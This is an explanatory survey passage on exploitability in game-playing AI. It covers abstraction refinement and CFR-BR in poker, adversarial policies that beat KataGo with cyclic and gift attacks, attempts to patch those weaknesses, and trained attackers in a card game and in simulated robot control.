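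A game like this usually has many equilibria, so the solver might have picked a bad one. Waugh and colleagues checked this by finding the least exploitable equilibrium of each card model. In the more detailed model, that equilibrium was still exploitable for 357.7, so choosing a different one would not have removed the problem.

They show how this happens with a small game. Player one chooses X or Y, the opponent chooses a, b, c or d, and the table gives player one's winnings.

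| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Y | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a model of the game includes only player one's move Y and the opponent's move c. Player one has to play Y, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If the designer adds X to the model, player one switches to it, because X earns 8 against an opponent who can only play c. In the full game, the opponent can reply to X with d and hold player one to 0.

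Adding options for the opponent to the model can also lower player one's guarantee in the full game. If the model gives the opponent only a and b, player one plays Y at least 5/8 of the time in every equilibrium, which guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. If the opponent can also choose c, Y becomes less attractive, and player one plays it only 6/11 of the time. The guarantee in the full game falls to about 3.27, because the model still lacks d, the reply that punishes X.

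### Training against an unrestricted opponent

In the last column of the Leduc table, extra detail never makes the strategy more exploitable. Waugh and colleagues prove that this always holds if the opponent in the model can do everything a real opponent can. The proof is essentially the one for anytime double oracle. A more detailed view adds to player one's available strategies without removing any, and the solution is whichever of them has the best worst-case result in the real game.

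Training against an unrestricted opponent makes a large difference. When player one knew nothing about their private card but trained against such an opponent, their strategy was exploitable for 219.3. It was exploitable for 491.0 when player one had a complete view of the cards but trained against an opponent who couldn't identify the face-up card.

Solving a large game with an unrestricted opponent would normally take far too much memory. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) avoids this problem in limit hold'em with an algorithm called CFR-BR, which uses CFR to train a simplified strategy against an opponent that plays the full, unsimplified game. In each iteration, CFR-BR picks one subgame at random, computes the opponent's best response there, updates the strategy, and discards the response. In the trunk, the part of the game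 before the subgames, the opponent learns its play with CFR. This opponent needs about 1 GB of memory, whereas storing an ordinary CFR opponent for the full game would need 140 TB.

The table compares the exploitability of CFR-BR and ordinary CFR in the full game, in mbb/h. In ordinary CFR, both players had the same simplified view of the game.

| Number of card groups per betting round | CFR, lowest point observed | CFR, after further training | CFR-BR |
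|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 277 | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 | 241 | 289 | 61 |

With CFR, the strategy moved closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game while becoming more exploitable in the real one. Johanson and colleagues call this overfitting. They report that it occurred in full limit hold'em, even though the reversals Waugh and colleagues had found were uncommon there with the usual ways of grouping cards. Even with only two card groups, CFR-BR produced a strategy that fit on a floppy disk and was exploitable for 218 mbb/h, less than most entries in the 2010 computer competition.

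The CFR-BR strategies nevertheless lost to the ordinary CFR strategies, by about 25 mbb/h with 10 groups and 18 with 9,000. They also lost more to a stronger program than the CFR strategies did. A designer who judged training by match results would have kept the CFR strategies, which were more exploitable.

CFR-BR requires exact best responses within each subgame. When these can't be computed, designers can train an attacker instead, as Anytime PSRO does and as researchers have tried with Go programs. However, the agent then learns to resist only the attacks that training finds.

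## What do attacks on superhuman Go programs show about learned agents?

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to compute a program's exploitability exactly. Researchers instead train an attacker to beat the program and treat its results as a lower bound on exploitability, so an attacker's failure does not prove that the program has no weakness. With this method, they found that KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, could lose nearly every game to an attacker that amateurs can beat.

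### Searching for a weakness

Local best response, the crude attacker that beat the poker programs of 2016, relies on assumptions about cards and betting that don't apply to Go. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker instead. It learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go through self-play, but it uses the opponent's network to predict replies when it searches ahead. It won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that didn't search, and 65% when the copy searched 800 positions per move.

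Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a similar method against KataGo. Their attackers are adversarial policies, meaning agents trained only to beat one fixed opponent, known as the victim. Training works as follows:

1. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's moves.
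3. It starts from random play against an early version of KataGo, then moves on to later versions and to versions that search more.

The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see the network's parameters. During a game, it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of Go is 0. An attacker that wins 97% of its games averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. An attacker that wins only 4% averages −0.92, which gives no useful lower bound because exploitability is never below 0.

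Exploitability also does little to distinguish one Go program from another. If a program always plays the same way, an opponent who finds one winning sequence of moves can repeat it every game. In principle, almost any imperfect program would lose every game to a best responder. The difficulty of finding a winning strategy is what matters in practice.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore propose three other measures:

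- **Human robustness:** the program never loses a game that a person of ordinary skill could have saved by taking over at the right moments.
- **Training-compute robustness:** beating the program requires a large amount of computing to train an attacker.
- **Inference-compute robustness:** the program's results against an attacker improve quickly when it searches more.

A successful attack puts only an upper limit on the second measure, since another attack may need fewer resources, and a failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit.

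Researchers can also search for difficult situations instead of difficult opponents. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MADRID, a method he tested on an agent that plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is. For each area, it keeps changing the starting situation to find one in which the agent does much worse than a reference player. This finds a variety of weaknesses, whereas a single attacker may keep using the same one.

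### How the attackers beat KataGo

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it uses the network to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. Even without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player.

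Their first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo used, an empty area earns points only if it borders stones of a single colour, and nobody removes hopeless stones before counting. The attacker secured one small corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed before capturing these stones, the attacker passed as well, and most of KataGo's area earned no points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

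A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, found a more serious weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds and captures the ring, which usually decides the game.

An amateur would see the danger and capture the weak stones inside the ring first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. This estimate often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the group.

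The second attacker beats KataGo, which is stronger than human professionals, but loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of cycle because a loss to an opponent that was simply better at Go would not reveal a specific weakness in KataGo. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should become rare among highly skilled players.

A human can learn the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several leading Go programs. The computer attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against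 Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves.

Searching more helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits per move and did no better with more, which suggests that its strategy doesn't depend on looking far ahead.

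### Patching known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later added more positions as people found new versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the patched networks, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

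Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later KataGo networks. Against the December 2023 version, a new cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from this attacker to the training data in February 2024. Against the May 2024 version, another attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It captured a larger and longer group than the original attack did.

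The table includes two other defences that Tseng and colleagues built themselves. The last column compares the total computing used to train the attacker with the total used to train the program.

| Defence | Type of attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's patches, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo's patches, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
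| KataGo's patches, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo's patches, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo's patches, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo's patches, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
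| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different type of network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The patches made attacks harder. Even at 10 million visits, the unpatched program lost more often than the May 2024 version did at 65,536. The rise from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't mean that the patches weakened KataGo, because each network faced a different attacker.

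In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position then forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's lost groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as input. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon beat that attacker more than 95% of the time with a moderate amount of search, and the final version also beat all the earlier attackers. But the next attacker could usually find another version of the cyclic attack. Humans found the differences between versions subtle and could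 defend against each about equally easily, but KataGo could not reliably apply what it had learned from one version to the next.

An attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%, while the attacker from the last round won 59%. Testing only the first of these attackers at 4,096 visits would have greatly overstated the strength of the defence.

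The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final program lost 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it had started from. Tseng and colleagues had accepted that it might lose some strength in exchange for more resistance to attacks.

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group was safe, and that this method failed on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. With enough search it reached the level of top humans, but a cyclic attacker still won 78% of games. Training that attacker took more computing than training the program. However,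 the original attacker also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training. Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training only against opponents with the same blind spot does little to correct it.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still improving. Its training site lists a large network released in April 2026 as the strongest so far, and volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has since released transformer-based networks that make its analysis significantly stronger. Greater strength doesn't show that the cyclic weakness is gone. The switch to transformers doesn't show this either, because the earlier transformer had the same weakness. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply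 directly to the current program.

The patches still depend on people finding mistakes. An interview published by Lantz describes an online community that looks for positions KataGo misreads, to use in its training. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still handle poorly.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. It describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without heavy fighting, and such a game does not resemble a cyclic attack. The match is better evidence of the size of KataGo's advantage over the best human than of its exploitability.

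Researchers also continue to use KataGo to judge moves. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) uses it at 1,000 visits to evaluate candidate moves for a test of language models that play Go. The positions come from game records, so errors that arise mainly under attack may matter little there. Those errors matter more when an opponent can choose the position.

### A wrong value in a game without secrets

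The refinement failures in Coin Toss and poker came from hidden information. Go has none, so a program with the exact value of every position could safely choose the best move without a gadget or a model of the opponent.

KataGo fails because its learned values are wrong. Suppose it can win only by capturing the stones inside a ring, but the network estimates a 95% chance of winning after the capture and 99% after playing elsewhere. KataGo loses if it chooses the move with the higher value. Searching further corrects the error only if the search reaches positions that the network judges correctly, and the capture of the ring may be many moves away.

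The opponent can still influence which positions arise. Suppose dangerous rings appear in one self-play game in 10,000, and KataGo misjudges all of them. Correcting the error would change the result of at most 0.01% of those games, so self-play provides little training signal for correcting it. An attacker can try to create a ring in every game, so, as with DeepStack's value network, a low average error is not enough to prevent exploitation.

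Some of the game theory therefore applies unchanged to learned agents. A trained attacker still gives a lower bound on exploitability, and match results give no upper bound. Like unsafe refinement, training against one fixed attacker guarantees nothing once the opponent changes.

The guarantee that refinement does no harm is much harder to carry over to Go programs. Nobody can calculate how well a best responder could do against KataGo before and after a patch, and changing a neural network's play in some positions can also alter its play in others. No theorem rules out a patch that removes one weakness and creates another. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but Wang and colleagues found that KataGo, which was trained by self-play, could still be exploited.

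Both groups suggest trying methods with a stronger basis in game theory, such as CFR, the regularised learning used for Stratego, or training against a population of agents. Neither group tested these on Go. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is in use, since their attackers relied on a victim that never changed. Another option is to train against many more attacks, but this would take a lot of computing, because finding the attacks in their nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

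How far the results apply beyond Go is less certain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder in more open-ended settings, because Go gives an attacker only a limited set of legal moves and the programs are already far better than humans. This argument is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it.

### Trained attackers in other settings

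Match results also hid a large difference in exploitability in a card game. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, studied this game, in which each player has a hidden hand and a 30-card deck. At the start of play, the opponent's cards could be in about 2¹⁰¹ arrangements, too many for safe refinement methods that list them all. The leading program, ByteRL, does not use search.

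Rubin's agent samples some of the possible arrangements of the hidden cards, evaluates its plans in each as though it could see every card, and chooses the plan with the best average result. This kind of search has no safety guarantee. One version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, which is practically even. Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each program. The attacker trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, while the one trained against the searching agent won only 61.9%.

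The comparison is inexact because the agent played the two matches under different conditions. In the even match, it sampled 64 arrangements and didn't know which cards were in its opponent's deck. Against the attacker, it sampled only 16 but knew the deck. A version that sampled 64 and knew the deck lost 69.3% of games to its attacker. Rubin trained only one attacker against each version, so some of the differences may be due to chance. He did not attack the agent that beat ByteRL 51.35% to 48.65% over 10,000 games under competition rules, but he thinks it is probably more exploitable.

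Even so, search without a guarantee appears to have made the agent harder to exploit. This is consistent with the poker experiments in which unsafe refinement often reduced exploitability. But a better attacker might win much more than 61.9% of games.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, show how much such results can depend on the choice of attacker. They trained agents to control simulated robots, using six defences against an attacker that slightly alters what the agent observes. They then trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings and picked the strongest 5% (about 22) against each agent. These groups barely overlapped, so settings that worked well against one defence were often ineffective against another.

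The damage also depended on the type of attacker. One agent, which controlled a walking robot, scored 5,781 without interference. The strongest attacker of one type reduced its score to 4,701, while an attacker of another type reduced it to 1,624. Average scores across attackers could also be misleading. In one comparison, the agent with the best average failed catastrophically against a few attackers, while an agent with a lower average never did.

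These attackers are not opponents in a game, so the scores do not measure exploitability in the game-theoretic sense. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) does not measure it either, because its attacker removes some of the moves available to agents trained by self-play, which no opponent could do under the rules of poker. The attacker did far more damage than removing moves at random, and further training did not help the agents recover.

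However, choosing an attacker is the same problem in a game. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. Testing all six methods took about 8,300 hours of processor time for each simulated robot, but covered only three ways of training an attacker.
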